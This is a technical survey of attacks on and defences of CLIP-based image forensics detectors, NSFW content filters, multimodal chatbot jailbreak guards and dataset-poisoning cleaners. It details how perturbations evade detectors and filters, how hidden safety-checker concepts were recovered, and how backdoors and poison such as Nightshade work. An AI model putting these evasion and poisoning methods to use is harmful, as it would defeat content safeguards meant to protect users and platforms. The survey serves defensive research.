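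De Rosa and colleagues attacked eight detectors, four convolutional and four built on CLIP-style models. When the attacker had full access to the detector, three attacks that computed a separate perturbation for each image succeeded every time. A fourth, which added the same pattern to every image, succeeded in more than 70% of cases. The CLIP-based detectors were no more robust than the convolutional ones.

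Attacks transferred poorly between convolutional and CLIP-based detectors. Perturbations computed on one type fooled the other in fewer than 46% of cases at the weaker of two attack strengths and fewer than 64% at the stronger. Perturbations aimed at convolutional detectors consist mostly of medium and high frequencies, while those aimed at CLIP-based detectors have lower frequencies and a cross-shaped spectrum, which comes from the vision transformer's square patches.

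Transferred attacks tended to make convolutional detectors accept generated images as real, which is the error a forger wants. Under these attacks, CLIP-based detectors more often flagged real images as generated, and only when the perturbation was strong enough to degrade the image noticeably.

### Detectors that share an encoder share weaknesses

*RAID* contains the clearest measurements of transfer between CLIP-based detectors. Eddoubi and colleagues tested seven detectors, three of which use CLIP. The first is Ojha and colleagues' detector. The second, by Koutlis and Papadopoulos, also uses features from CLIP's intermediate layers. The third is the CLIP version of DRCT, a method that trains on difficult pairs of real images and their reconstructions by a diffusion model. The other four detectors are convolutional. They are DRCT's other version, which uses the ConvNeXt network, Corvi and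 colleagues' detector, Wang and colleagues' detector, and one that examines patches of 9 × 9 pixels.

Their attack success rate is not a share of images. It is the relative fall in AUROC:

$$\text{ASR}=100\cdot\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{clean}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{attacked}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{clean}}}$$

A fall from 0.90 to 0.45 is therefore an ASR of 50%, although the detector then ranks images no better than chance. Values well above 50% mean the ranking has reversed. The table gives the ASR at a perturbation budget of 16/255. Each row names the detector the researchers used to compute the perturbations, and each column names the detector they tested.

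| Computed on | Ojha (CLIP) | Koutlis (CLIP) | DRCT (CLIP) | DRCT (ConvNeXt) | Corvi (ResNet) | Wang (ResNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ojha (CLIP) | 100.0% | 92.4% | 95.3% | 21.6% | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| Koutlis (CLIP) | 77.6% | 93.7% | 89.3% | 52.4% | 4.4% | 3.8% |
| DRCT (CLIP) | 91.6% | 95.4% | 100.0% | 46.3% | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Corvi (ResNet) | 9.9% | 41.4% | 7.5% | 90.8% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| All detectors except the one tested | 86.5% | 94.3% | 97.6% | 78.2% | 87.0% | 73.5% |

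Perturbations made on one CLIP-based detector cut the AUROC of the other two by 77.6% to 95.4%, but lowered the AUROC of the two ResNet detectors by at most 5.5%. The other convolutional detectors had larger drops than the ResNets, at 21.6% to 52.4% for the ConvNeXt version of DRCT and 27.8% to 31.8% for the patch-based detector.

The vulnerable detectors all use CLIP, and their training data cannot explain this pattern. Eddoubi and colleagues retrained Ojha and colleagues' detector and both ResNet detectors on the same dataset, D3, yet perturbations hardly transferred from Ojha and colleagues' detector to the ResNet detectors. They transferred easily to the two other CLIP-based detectors, which still had their original weights, trained on other data.

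Mavali and colleagues found the same at half the perturbation budget, 8/255. Perturbations computed on DRCT's CLIP version lowered the AUROC of Ojha and colleagues' detector from 0.914 to 0.180, while those computed on two convolutional detectors lowered it only to 0.805 and 0.775. Attacks made on CLIP can also work against a convolutional detector. Perturbations computed on DRCT's CLIP version lowered the AUROC of its ConvNeXt version from 0.856 to 0.164, perhaps because the two versions share a training method and data.

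An attacker may therefore not need the detector's own linear layer, and could train another one on CLIP features and attack that instead. For the same reason, a second CLIP-based detector adds little security, and unsafe-image filters that use CLIP embeddings are also vulnerable.

### Attacking several detectors at once

An attacker who doesn't know which kind of detector to expect can compute one perturbation against several. Eddoubi and colleagues' version looks for the change $\delta$ that maximises the average error $L$ of $M$ detectors $f_m$, where $y$ is the correct label:

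$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}L\bigl(f_m(x+\delta),y\bigr)$$

Each of the seven detectors was held out in turn and attacked with perturbations computed on the other six. At a perturbation size of 16/255, the AUROC of every held-out detector fell to between 0.02 and 0.36. Attacks on single CLIP-based detectors had barely affected the two ResNet detectors, but in this test their AUROCs fell to 0.13 and 0.26.

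As a control, the researchers replaced the computed perturbation with random Gaussian noise, clipped to the same limit. Across three budgets, the noise averaged an ASR of 9.8% to 15.9%, compared with 64.8% to 86.8% for the attack. The damage therefore comes mainly from the direction of the changes, not from a general loss of image quality.

The test overstates what a forger could achieve, partly because it alters real images to look generated as well as generated images to look real. A forger can alter only the forgery. Under the attack, the AUROC of Ojha and colleagues' detector fell from about 0.9 to 0.12. If the detector's scores are normally distributed with equal spread and the attack moved both groups equally far, altering only the generated images would have left the AUROC at about 0.52. The detector would still be useless, because its ranking would be close to chance, but it would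 no longer tend to rate real images as more likely to be generated than the generated ones.

The held-out detectors were also similar to some of the other six. When Ojha and colleagues' detector was left out, for example, two other CLIP-based detectors remained. The finished dataset, whose perturbations target all seven detectors, had a weaker effect on nine others that weren't used to make it. At 16/255, four linear classifiers on other encoders lost 12.6% to 27.7% of their AUROC, and five independently trained detectors lost 20.0% to 81.1%. Eddoubi and colleagues therefore treat the dataset as a test that can show a detector isn't robust but can't show that it is.

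Perturbations of 16/255 may be visible. Eddoubi and colleagues found measurable changes to image structure at that size and do not call them imperceptible. At 8/255 the distortion was smaller, but the AUROC of Ojha and colleagues' detector still fell to 0.22 when that detector was held out.

### Perturbed images after compression

Social networks usually shrink and compress uploaded images, which can damage an adversarial perturbation. In *RAID*, saving the images as JPEGs at quality 75 lowered the attack success rate against Ojha and colleagues' detector from 86.5% to 45.2% with a perturbation limit of 16/255, and from 75.3% to 21.4% with a limit of 8/255. Compression weakened the attack less against the convolutional detectors.

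An attacker can prepare for this by randomly resizing the image at each step of the calculation, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on exact pixel positions. Mavali and colleagues compared attacks with and without this precaution at a budget of 8/255, never using the tested detector to calculate the perturbation. "Medium" processing shrinks the image to 75% of its size and applies JPEG compression at quality 50, which they consider close to what social networks do. "Heavy" processing adds blur and noise and compresses much more. These are the AUROCs of Ojha and colleagues' detector.

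| Images | No processing | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not attacked | 0.914 | 0.895 | 0.897 |
| Attack without random resizing | 0.000 | 0.515 | 0.637 |
| Attack with random resizing | 0.001 | 0.060 | 0.479 |

Ordinary compression barely affects this detector and does little to protect it from an attacker who expects the compression. Even processing heavy enough to visibly degrade the image only brings the detector back up to about chance.

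### Attacks on commercial detectors

Companies sell access to detectors without publishing how they work, so an attack on one has to transfer from other models. Mavali and colleagues tried such an attack on HIVE's detector with 200 images, using perturbations computed on four open detectors, two of them CLIP-based, and HIVE confirmed the results. Its detector's AUROC was 0.989 on unaltered images, higher than any of the open detectors, and fell to 0.868 at a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 0.766 at 8/255. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of real images, the share of generated images it caught fell from 99% to 30%.

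Part of that fall comes from false alarms. On the Chameleon images, when the perturbation increased from 4/255 to 8/255, HIVE's accuracy on attacked generated pictures rose from 72% to 82%, but its accuracy on attacked real pictures fell from 82% to 69%. Mavali and colleagues suggest that strong perturbations look artificial to the detector. If so, a forger might do better with a smaller change.

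Eddoubi and colleagues tested the commercial detectors HIVE and Sightengine on 50 generated images from *RAID* before and after perturbation. Sightengine identified 66% of the images as generated before perturbation and none after. HIVE's rate fell from 60% to 44%, a difference of eight images. The 60% is far below HIVE's near-perfect result in the other study, possibly because the *RAID* images are small crops with realistic compression.

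Both samples are small, the companies may have changed their detectors since, and it is unclear from the tests whether either detector uses CLIP. Even so, the tests show that keeping a detector's design and weights private does not reliably protect it from perturbations computed on public models.

### A robust encoder as a defence

Mavali and colleagues' results suggest that adversarial fine-tuning preserves most of the subtle patterns that reveal a generated image. They replaced the encoder in Ojha and colleagues' detector with one fine-tuned by FARE's method and retrained only the linear layer. The AUROC on unaltered images fell from 0.914 with the original encoder to 0.883 with one fine-tuned at 2/255 and 0.844 with one fine-tuned at 4/255.

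The attack with random resizing had reduced the original detector's AUROC to 0.001, but the 4/255 version kept an AUROC of 0.72 or 0.76 under the same attack (the paper's table and text disagree). After medium processing it scored about 0.77. Of the two, it did worse on clean images but better under this attack, which is the usual trade-off.

The paper tests the defended detectors against the same attacks as the original one and describes none designed for the new encoder. The perturbations targeted ordinary CLIP and convolutional networks, so part of the improvement may come from the defender using an encoder the attacks did not target. An attacker could also target the fine-tuned encoder, which is public, so 0.72 is best read as an upper limit.

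## Unsafe images: content filters built on CLIP embeddings

Whether an image is unsafe depends on the operator's policy, unlike whether a generative model produced it, which is a question of fact. A museum may allow a photo of a nude statue on its website, while a school may forbid the same photo. A filter can therefore recognise what an image shows and still misclassify it under another operator's policy.

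Developers usually call forbidden pictures NSFW, "not safe for work". Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, point out that the label doesn't specify which exposed body parts count or how to treat art. Systems also differ in how they treat suggestive pictures that are not pornographic. The image tagger described in *LAION-5B* (2022), a paper on a public dataset of about five billion image-text pairs, counts its "sexy" category as unsafe. A convolutional classifier in Leu and colleagues' audit has the same category but flags an image only if its "porn" score is high. Croce and colleagues, who tested filters against attacks, used "sexy" as a class for doubtful cases. The same swimsuit photograph could therefore count as unsafe, safe or doubtful, depending on the system, even if all three classified it as "sexy".

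*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) divides unsafe images into 11 categories and offers a classifier that lets users choose which categories to forbid. Art remains difficult to classify. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) tested three NSFW classifiers on artistic nudes and found biases related to gender and artistic style, as well as technical limits that are most evident when a classifier is given only the image.

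### The LAION detector

LAION, the organisation behind the LAION-5B dataset, also released a detector that uses CLIP's frozen features. *CLIP based NSFW Detector* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes a small network that takes an image's CLIP ViT-L/14 embedding and returns a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means NSFW. It was trained on about 240,000 embeddings. Not all of the labels were checked by hand, so Schuhmann warns against using this data as a test set and provides a separate, manually labelled one.

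NVIDIA's data-preparation software includes a version of the detector. The software's documentation page *nemo_curator.models.nsfw* describes a four-layer network. The layer sizes imply about 214,000 parameters, far more than a linear classifier needs.

LAION at first let users decide whether to filter the dataset with the detector. After links to child sexual abuse material were found in LAION-5B, LAION removed such links by matching the images against digital fingerprints of known material. It also used the detector to drop 176 million images, about 3% of the dataset, from a "research-safe" release. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of safe images, roughly 58 million of the dropped images, or a third, would have been safe.

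### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

The safety checker released with Stable Diffusion needs no training. It computes the CLIP embedding $u$ of each generated image and compares it with 17 stored text embeddings $c_1,\dots,c_{17}$, each of which represents a forbidden concept and has its own threshold $\lambda_j$. The user gets a black image instead of the picture if, for at least one concept,

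$$s(u,c_j)>\lambda_j-\delta\,z(u).$$

Here $z(u)$ is 1 if the image is close to any of three further "special care" concepts and 0 otherwise, and $\delta$ is how much such a match lowers the thresholds.

Unlike WinCLIP, the checker doesn't compare an image with descriptions of the normal case. Anything that raises an image's similarity to a forbidden concept therefore makes the checker more likely to flag the image, even if a harmless description would fit much better.

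The developers published the 17 vectors but not the words behind them, and CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* has "More information needed" in most fields. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) recovered the words by comparing the vectors with the CLIP embeddings of candidate terms. They found exact matches for 15 of the 17 and near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 concern nudity or sex, and the three special-care concepts are depictions of children.

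The developers told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the words to spare users explicit language. Rando and colleagues consider this concern valid but argue that the secrecy did more harm than good, because other developers who used the checker in their products could not tell what it failed to cover.

### What the filters miss and what they wrongly block

The largest gap in the Stable Diffusion checker is violence, which none of its 17 concepts covers. As a result, it did not block any of the violent or gory images that Rando and colleagues generated, including violent images of children. The checker is also unreliable on sexual content. It passed about half of the images generated from one explicit request.

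Leu and colleagues tested the CLIP-based filters and the convolutional classifier on photographs they treated as safe. The table shows the share that each filter wrongly flagged. MSCOCO contains everyday photographs, and GCC contains pictures collected more loosely from the web. The first three figures for the convolutional classifier come from the paper's counts of flagged images, which do not match two of its printed percentages.

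| Filter | Photographs without people | MSCOCO | GCC | GCC, women | GCC, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION detector | 0.01% | 2.1% | 7.5% | 18.5% | 0.7% |
| Stable Diffusion checker | 1.1% | 1.2% | 4.7% | 5.5% | 4.1% |
| Convolutional classifier | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |

The LAION detector almost never flags a picture without people, but it flags nearly one in five GCC pictures of women, 28 times the rate for men. Most of these women are doing ordinary things such as playing sports, eating or posing. Leu and colleagues masked parts of the images to see which ones influenced the score, and found that the detector relied mainly on faces, especially women's. Some GCC pictures may be suggestive enough for a strict policy to forbid, but that is unlikely to explain the gap between women and men.

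Such errors change any dataset that a developer filters this way. The GCC sample has 1.75 pictures of men for each picture of women. Removing everything the LAION detector flags would raise the ratio to about 2.1.

Unlike the other two filters, the Stable Diffusion checker mistakenly flags pictures of sausages, bananas and doughnuts. Leu and colleagues suspected that some of its hidden concepts resemble these shapes, and the list of concepts that Rando and colleagues recovered supports this. Rando and colleagues also asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the checker blocked 8 of 15. It blocked none when they replaced his name with "Joe Biden", "Penelope Cruz", "a man" or "a woman".

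The convolutional classifier may miss more unsafe images than the other two, so its low false-alarm rate does not necessarily make it the best of the three. Leu and colleagues did not measure missed content because reliable test sets were lacking and downloading such material raises ethical problems. *UnsafeBench* has since supplied 10,000 labelled images, both real and AI-generated. The generated images tend to be noisier and more complex, so a filter's accuracy on photographs may not carry over to them.

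Newer and much larger models also miss unsafe images. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* tested classifiers including GPT-4o and Gemini on 36,000 synthetic images that varied the context around the forbidden content. The classifiers missed between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual images. The researchers designed the set to expose failures, so these rates should be higher than in ordinary use, but someone trying to evade a filter would also look for such cases.

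### The LAION detector under attack

Croce and colleagues attacked the LAION detector in 2025, changing each colour value by at most 8/255. Without an attack, the detector caught 99.6% of unsafe images and accepted 98.2% of safe ones. It caught 0% of unsafe images when the attacker had full access to both CLIP and the small network, and 28.2% when the attacker had access only to the public CLIP encoder.

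Croce and colleagues consider the second attacker realistic because many systems combine a public encoder with private components. For this detector, the first attacker is just as realistic, because LAION also published the small network. Anyone who uses the detector unchanged should expect the 0% figure to apply. The 28.2% figure is more relevant to an operator who trains a private classifier on CLIP embeddings. It is consistent with the finding that attacks transfer easily between detectors of AI-generated images that share CLIP's encoder.

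The vulnerability is not specific to CLIP. Qu and colleagues report that NudeNet, a nudity detector, classified only 29.3% of images correctly after minimal perturbations.

### Adding a robust nearest-neighbour detector

As a repair, Croce and colleagues propose a second detector that uses a CLIP encoder made robust by FARE's adversarial fine-tuning. It stores the embeddings $r_1,\dots,r_n$ of labelled safe and unsafe images and gives a new image with embedding $u$ the label of the most similar one,

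$$\text{label}(u)=y_k,\qquad k=\arg\max_i\,s(u,r_i),$$

where $y_i$ is the label of stored image $i$. The store is less than 1% of the size of the LAION detector's training set. The combined filter rejects an image if either detector flags it.

In the table, each attack had access to the encoder of the detector under test but not to its small network or stored images.

| Detector | Safe images accepted | Unsafe images caught | Safe images accepted, attacked | Unsafe images caught, attacked |
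|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION detector | 98.2% | 99.6% | 13.1% | 28.2% |
| Nearest neighbour, ordinary CLIP | 95.4% | 99.4% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Nearest neighbour, robust CLIP | 92.2% | 98.4% | 56.4% | 82.8% |
| LAION detector and robust nearest neighbour | 89.6% | 99.8% | 9.3% | 91.0% |

The combination catches 91.0% of attacked unsafe images, but it wrongly rejects 10.4% of unaltered safe images, compared with 1.8% for the LAION detector alone. The 10.4% may be slightly too high, because the other detector wrongly rejects 7.8% on its own, so the combination could reject at most 9.6% of the same images.

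Croce and colleagues think the loss is acceptable for cleaning a dataset, where a missed image may do more harm than a discarded one. A platform might find it unacceptable to block one in ten legitimate uploads. The rule also makes it easier for an attacker to get a safe image rejected, because fooling one of the two detectors is enough. Under such an attack, the combination accepts only 9.3% of safe images.

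Croce and colleagues computed the 91.0% for the combined filter by attacking each detector separately and counting an unsafe image as missed only if both attacks succeeded. They call the result a lower bound on robustness, reasoning that a real attacker needs one perturbation that fools both detectors, which is harder than finding one for each. This holds only if each separate attack was as strong as possible, and the attack on the LAION detector was not. That detector catches nothing when the attacker has full access to it, so the same count would then give at most 82.8%, the figure for the robust detector alone. An attacker who also knew the stored images might lower that further. But a single perturbation that fools both detectors may be hard to find, so only a joint attack with full access would show how well the combination works.

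The fine-tuning method also matters. In a version of the test with the third class for doubtful images, a ViT-B/16 encoder fine-tuned with FARE labelled 94.8% of unaltered unsafe images correctly, compared with 32.2% for one fine-tuned with TeCoA. Croce and colleagues suspect that TeCoA did worse because it uses ImageNet labels.

### Guards for multimodal chatbots

A chatbot that accepts images needs a filter that examines both the image and the question, because a jailbreak may pair a harmless-looking image with a harmless-looking question.

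Nian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *JailDAM*, built such a guard without training it on harmful inputs. GPT-4o first turns a written content policy into about 40 short concepts per category, and CLIP's text encoder embeds them. For each incoming text or image with embedding $e$, the guard then computes

$$z=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{eP^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

where the rows of $P$ are the stored concepts and $d$ is the embedding's length. The vector $z$ describes how the input relates to every forbidden concept. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, learns to reproduce these vectors for safe inputs only. A large reconstruction error suggests that a new input relates to the concepts in a way that safe inputs do not.

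JailDAM reached an AUROC of 95.5% across three collections of jailbreaks, compared with 85.1% for the next-best method. A second version puts a warning in front of any flagged request before the chatbot sees it. With this warning, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 97.0% of the jailbreaks in one collection, up from 28.4%.

Later results are less favourable. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) measured an AUROC of 78.9% for JailDAM, which rose to 91.5% when the researchers also modelled malicious inputs. A detector that uses the chatbot's own internal layers reached 98.6%. CLIP's embeddings therefore seem to leave out some of what distinguishes a jailbreak, though a guard built on them can work with chatbots whose internals are private.

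Nian and colleagues' own figures also vary. On JailBreakV-28K, their main results give an AUROC of 94.7%, but their comparison of the guard with and without updates gives 87.3% with updates. The updates replace rarely used concepts with new ones derived from incoming requests. They improve accuracy but also let anyone who sends requests influence the guard, a risk it shares with OOD detectors that learn during use. The three collections are older than JailDAM, so none of their jailbreaks targeted it.

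*VLMShield* (2026) cuts long prompts into overlapping pieces, embeds them with CLIP, and classifies the text and image embeddings together. The paper tests this guard against attackers who know exactly how it works and can alter the text, the image or both. It multiplies the attack success rate by the rate at which the chatbot, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, produces harmful content, to account for whether an attack still works on the chatbot. The product equals the true success rate only if the second rate covers just the inputs that got past the guard.

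Another approach changes the chatbot's image encoder so that it passes on less of an image's unsafe content. *ShieldCLIP* (2026) is a safety-tuned version of CLIP that suppresses explicit details but keeps the general scene. When LLaVA used it to describe unsafe pictures from two sources, 12.5% and 6.2% of the descriptions were harmful, compared with 14.6% and 7.5% for its predecessor, Safe-CLIP. On a third source, ShieldCLIP's rate was 2.5%, slightly worse than the 2.2% of a competing encoder, SafeR-CLIP. A description counted as harmful if either of two language models flagged it. These tests used real unsafe images, so they do not show whether a perturbed image could restore the details that the encoder suppresses.

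## Poisoned training data: using CLIP to clean datasets

Anyone who can add samples to a training set can change what a model learns from it. A poisoned sample is one that an attacker planted or altered for this purpose. A mislabelled sample, such as a picture of a ship labelled "aeroplane", can look the same but is accidental, and scattered accidents don't push the model towards one particular error. Poison works by changing the model's weights, whereas an adversarial example fools a trained model without changing them. The categories can overlap, because some attackers hide a small computed perturbation in the images they plant.

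Many poisoning attacks plant a backdoor, which makes the model output the attacker's target class whenever an input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in one corner.

### Labels that contradict the picture and labels that fit it

A cleaning tool that uses CLIP to check whether an image matches its label can directly detect only poisoned images whose labels are wrong, because a label that fits the image produces no mismatch. The tool can't tell whether a wrong label was deliberate or accidental, but a developer can usually discard the image either way.

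| Type of poison | What the attacker changes | Does the label fit the picture? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic backdoor | Adds the same pattern to images from various classes and relabels them as the target class | No | BadNets |
| Dynamic backdoor | The same, with a trigger that varies from image to image | No | WaNet |
| Clean-image backdoor | Changes labels only | No | FLIP |
| Clean-label backdoor | Adds a pattern to images of the target class and keeps their labels | Yes | SIG |
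| Perturbed image with a true caption | Shifts the image's features towards another concept | Yes | Nightshade |

### How CLIP-guided backdoor defence works

*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP to clean the training set of an ordinary image classifier. Its method, CGD, adds a second test for poisoned images whose labels match what they show.

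The developer first trains a classifier on the whole dataset, poison included. CGD then computes two scores for each image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, one from CLIP as a zero-shot classifier and one from the suspect classifier as it stood after five rounds of training:

$$S_i^{\text{CLIP}}=-\log p_{\text{CLIP}}(y_i\mid x_i),\qquad S_i^{\text{model}}=-\log p_{\text{model}}(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Each score measures how improbable the given label is according to a model. Xu and colleagues call these entropy scores, but note that they do not measure overall uncertainty, as entropy usually does. If CLIP gives the label "aeroplane" a probability of 0.01 for the picture of a ship, the score is 4.6. With the correct label and a probability of 0.9, the score would be 0.1.

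A high score from CLIP suggests a wrong label, while an unusually low score from the suspect classifier suggests a poisoned image. A trigger is easy to learn, so after a few rounds of training the classifier is often more confident about images that contain it than about ordinary ones. The classifier's score can therefore expose clean-label poison, which CLIP scores as correctly labelled.

CGD converts both scores to percentile ranks, $r^{\text{CLIP}}$ and $r^{\text{model}}$, and splits the dataset:

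- An image counts as clean if $r^{\text{CLIP}}\le 0.8$ and $r^{\text{model}}\ge 0.2$.
- An image counts as suspect if $r^{\text{CLIP}}>0.9$ or $r^{\text{model}}<0.1$.
- CGD leaves out the remaining images.

Because the cutoffs are based on rank, the suspect set always contains between 10% and 20% of the data, however much of it is poisoned. If 5% of the dataset is poisoned, at least half of the suspect images are clean.

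CGD then fine-tunes the suspect classifier. With $D_c$ for the clean set, $D_p$ for the suspect set, and $q_i$ for a model's probabilities over all classes, it minimises

$$-\sum_{D_c}\log p(y_i\mid x_i)+0.025\sum_{D_p}\log p(y_i\mid x_i)+0.0005\sum_{D_p}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q_i^{\text{CLIP}}\,\|\,q_i^{\text{model}}\bigr)$$

The first term teaches the classifier the correct labels of clean images. The second makes it less confident in the given labels of suspect images, which breaks the link between trigger and target class. On its own, the second term would also reduce confidence in the correct labels of the many unpoisoned images in the suspect set, and it doesn't indicate which label is right. The third term provides that guidance by pulling the classifier towards CLIP's predictions. Although its weight is tiny, in one comparison the average attack success rate (ASR) was 53.5% without CLIP's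 guidance and 0.1% with it.

### Results of the defence

Xu and colleagues tested CGD on 11 backdoor attacks. They poisoned 5% of the data, or 50% for clean-label attacks. On CIFAR-10, the 50% must mean half of the target class, because clean-label attacks poison only images from that class, which makes up a tenth of the dataset. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of triggered images from other classes that the classifier assigns to the target class.

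| Dataset | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | 93.2% | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.4% | 69.4% | 79.5% | 0.6% |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 97.1% | 96.8% | 94.4% | 1.0% |
| ImageNet subset | 54.9% | 54.6% | 86.4% | 0.1% |

The best of the eight other defences tested on CIFAR-10 left an average ASR of 20.3%. CGD also takes under three minutes once the suspect classifier exists. However, some drops in accuracy don't show up in its averages. For clean-label attacks on road signs, clean accuracy fell from 98.4% to 94.7%, more than tripling the number of errors.

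Xu and colleagues also repeated the split with each score alone. These are the ASRs that remained on average.

| Score used to split the data | Classic | Dynamic | Clean-label | Clean-image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP only | 0.6% | 4.7% | 46.4% | 3.6% |
| Suspect classifier only | 1.0% | 57.7% | 1.3% | 38.7% |
| Both | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

CLIP's score handles wrong labels, but clean-label attacks still succeed nearly half the time. The suspect classifier's score is better against clean-label attacks and less effective on wrong labels. Either score alone is enough to stop classic backdoors.

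CGD depends on CLIP being able to recognize the classes in the dataset. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, CLIP classified only 13.4% of images correctly, and a dynamic attack called BPP still succeeded on 100% of triggered images after cleaning. A CLIP model trained on more data reached 38.8% accuracy and reduced the attack success rate to 2.6%. On tissue images, the attack success rate after cleaning was 69.5% with the original CLIP and 6.1% with a medical version.

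In another test, Xu and colleagues added noise to CLIP's outputs until its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 11.6%, and CGD still kept every ASR at 5% or less. With 100 classes, 11.6% is almost 12 times chance accuracy, whereas 13.4% on ten digits is barely better than guessing.

### Adaptive attacks on the defence

Xu and colleagues tried two kinds of attack designed to evade CGD. One makes a clean-label trigger harder to learn, so that the suspect classifier is less confident about images containing it. It randomly hides half of the trigger's 16 patches, makes the trigger half transparent, or does both. CGD reduced the ASR of these versions from 91.1–100% to 1.0–2.4%. Many poisoned images escaped the split, but they carried only weak traces of the trigger.

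The other attack tries to confuse CLIP by mixing the features of two classes in one image and labeling it as a third. Its ASR fell from 85.0% to 0.3% in one version and from 77.7% to 1.2% in another. CLIP may give similar probabilities to the two classes in the picture, but it gives a low probability to the third.

The mixing attack is therefore a weak test, because the label still doesn't match the picture. A more direct attack, which neither adaptive test covers, would perturb each poisoned image until CLIP matches it to the false label. CLIP's weights are public, and tiny perturbations easily make it misclassify images. If such a perturbation survived the developer's image processing, the developer would have only the suspect classifier's score to detect the poison, and that score alone performs badly against dynamic triggers.

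Xu and colleagues also prove a bound on the share of wrongly labelled poisoned samples that the split catches. If each such sample exceeds the CLIP cutoff with probability at least $1-\alpha$, then among $n$ independent samples the share caught falls below $1-\alpha-\varepsilon$ with probability at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. But the theorem assumes that CLIP separates poisoned samples from clean ones, and an adaptive attacker would try to prevent that. It also requires scores from models that were not trained on the samples, whereas CGD's suspect classifier was trained on them.

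### When the cleaner has a backdoor of its own

CLIP can contain a backdoor, since its training data comes from the web. Xu and colleagues tested whether a backdoored CLIP would pass its backdoor on to the classifier it helps to clean. CLIP's backdoor and the classifier's both used BadNets triggers.

| Backdoor in CLIP, compared with the one in the dataset | Clean accuracy | ASR, dataset's trigger | ASR, CLIP's trigger |
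|---|---|---|---|
| Different trigger | 92.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Same trigger, different target class | 92.3% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Same trigger, same target class | 92.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

CGD removed the dataset's backdoor each time, and the backdoor in CLIP did not take effect. Xu and colleagues explain that BadNets uses a simple, fixed pattern, which either CLIP's score or the suspect classifier's score can reveal.

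The test with different triggers is easy because CLIP's trigger does not appear in the dataset, so the retrained classifier cannot learn it from CLIP. When the trigger and target class are both the same, CLIP should agree with the false labels, and its score should miss the poison. Detection then depends on the suspect classifier's score alone. That is enough for classic backdoors such as BadNets, where the comparison of scores showed an ASR of 1.0%. For dynamic triggers, the same comparison showed an ASR of 57.7%, even with a clean CLIP guiding the retraining. The good result for BadNets therefore gives little reason to expect protection if CLIP and the dataset share a more elaborate trigger.

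The explanation also covers only how CGD finds the poison, not how it retrains the classifier. If CLIP has the same trigger but a different target, CGD's third loss term should pull triggered images towards CLIP's target class. The ASR for that class was only 0.6%, but it is unclear why. CLIP's backdoor may have been too weak to affect the classifier, but the paper does not report how reliably the backdoored CLIP responded to its own trigger.

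### Filtering web data by similarity

CGD needs a fixed list of classes. Datasets for training text-to-image models and CLIP itself have free-form captions, and their builders commonly use a simpler filter. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) describes the procedure. The builder computes the CLIP embeddings of an image and its caption, $u$ and $v$, and keeps the pair only if

$$s(u,v)>t.$$

The threshold $t$ was 0.3 for LAION-400M and 0.28 for the English part of LAION-5B. DataComp, a benchmark for methods of building such datasets, instead sets the threshold to keep the top 30% of pairs. This threshold is 0.281 with CLIP ViT-B/32 but 0.243 with ViT-L/14, so a threshold chosen for one model does not suit another.

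The filter is meant to improve the trained model by removing pairs whose caption has little to do with the picture, such as a product photograph captioned with a file name. In one experiment in *DataComp* (2023), the filter reduced a pool of 1.28 billion pairs to 384 million, and a CLIP model trained on these reached 57.8% accuracy on ImageNet. Adding a filter based on image content left 140 million pairs and raised accuracy to 63.1%. Neither accuracy figure measures protection against deliberately planted pairs.

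The simplest way past the filter is to write the caption on the image. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) notes that a picture containing words from its caption can get a very high CLIP score even if it shows something else. It proposes mirroring each image before scoring it, because CLIP is much worse at reading mirrored text but still recognises mirrored objects. This suits images that contain caption text by accident, but a poisoner who knew about it could write the words backwards so that mirroring makes them readable.

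### Nightshade: the filter against two kinds of poison

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) tested similarity filtering on poison for text-to-image models in *Nightshade*. Such poison might be meant to make a model draw cats when someone asks for a dog. The developers offer Nightshade to artists to deter companies from training on their work without permission, so the "attacker" may be the owner of the images.

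Such an attack needs surprisingly few poisoned samples because they only have to outweigh the clean images related to one concept. These models train on hundreds of millions of images, but over 92% of the concepts in one popular dataset each appear in fewer than 0.04% of its captions.

Shan and colleagues first tried pairing pictures of cats with captions about dogs. With 1,000 such pairs among 100,000 clean ones, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on models that had already been trained on far larger datasets. Nightshade instead starts from a real photograph $x$ of a dog with its true caption. It generates a typical picture of a cat, $x^a$, and looks for a change $\delta$ that minimises

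$$\|F(x+\delta)-F(x^a)\|_2^2+\alpha\max\bigl(d(\delta)-0.07,\,0\bigr),$$

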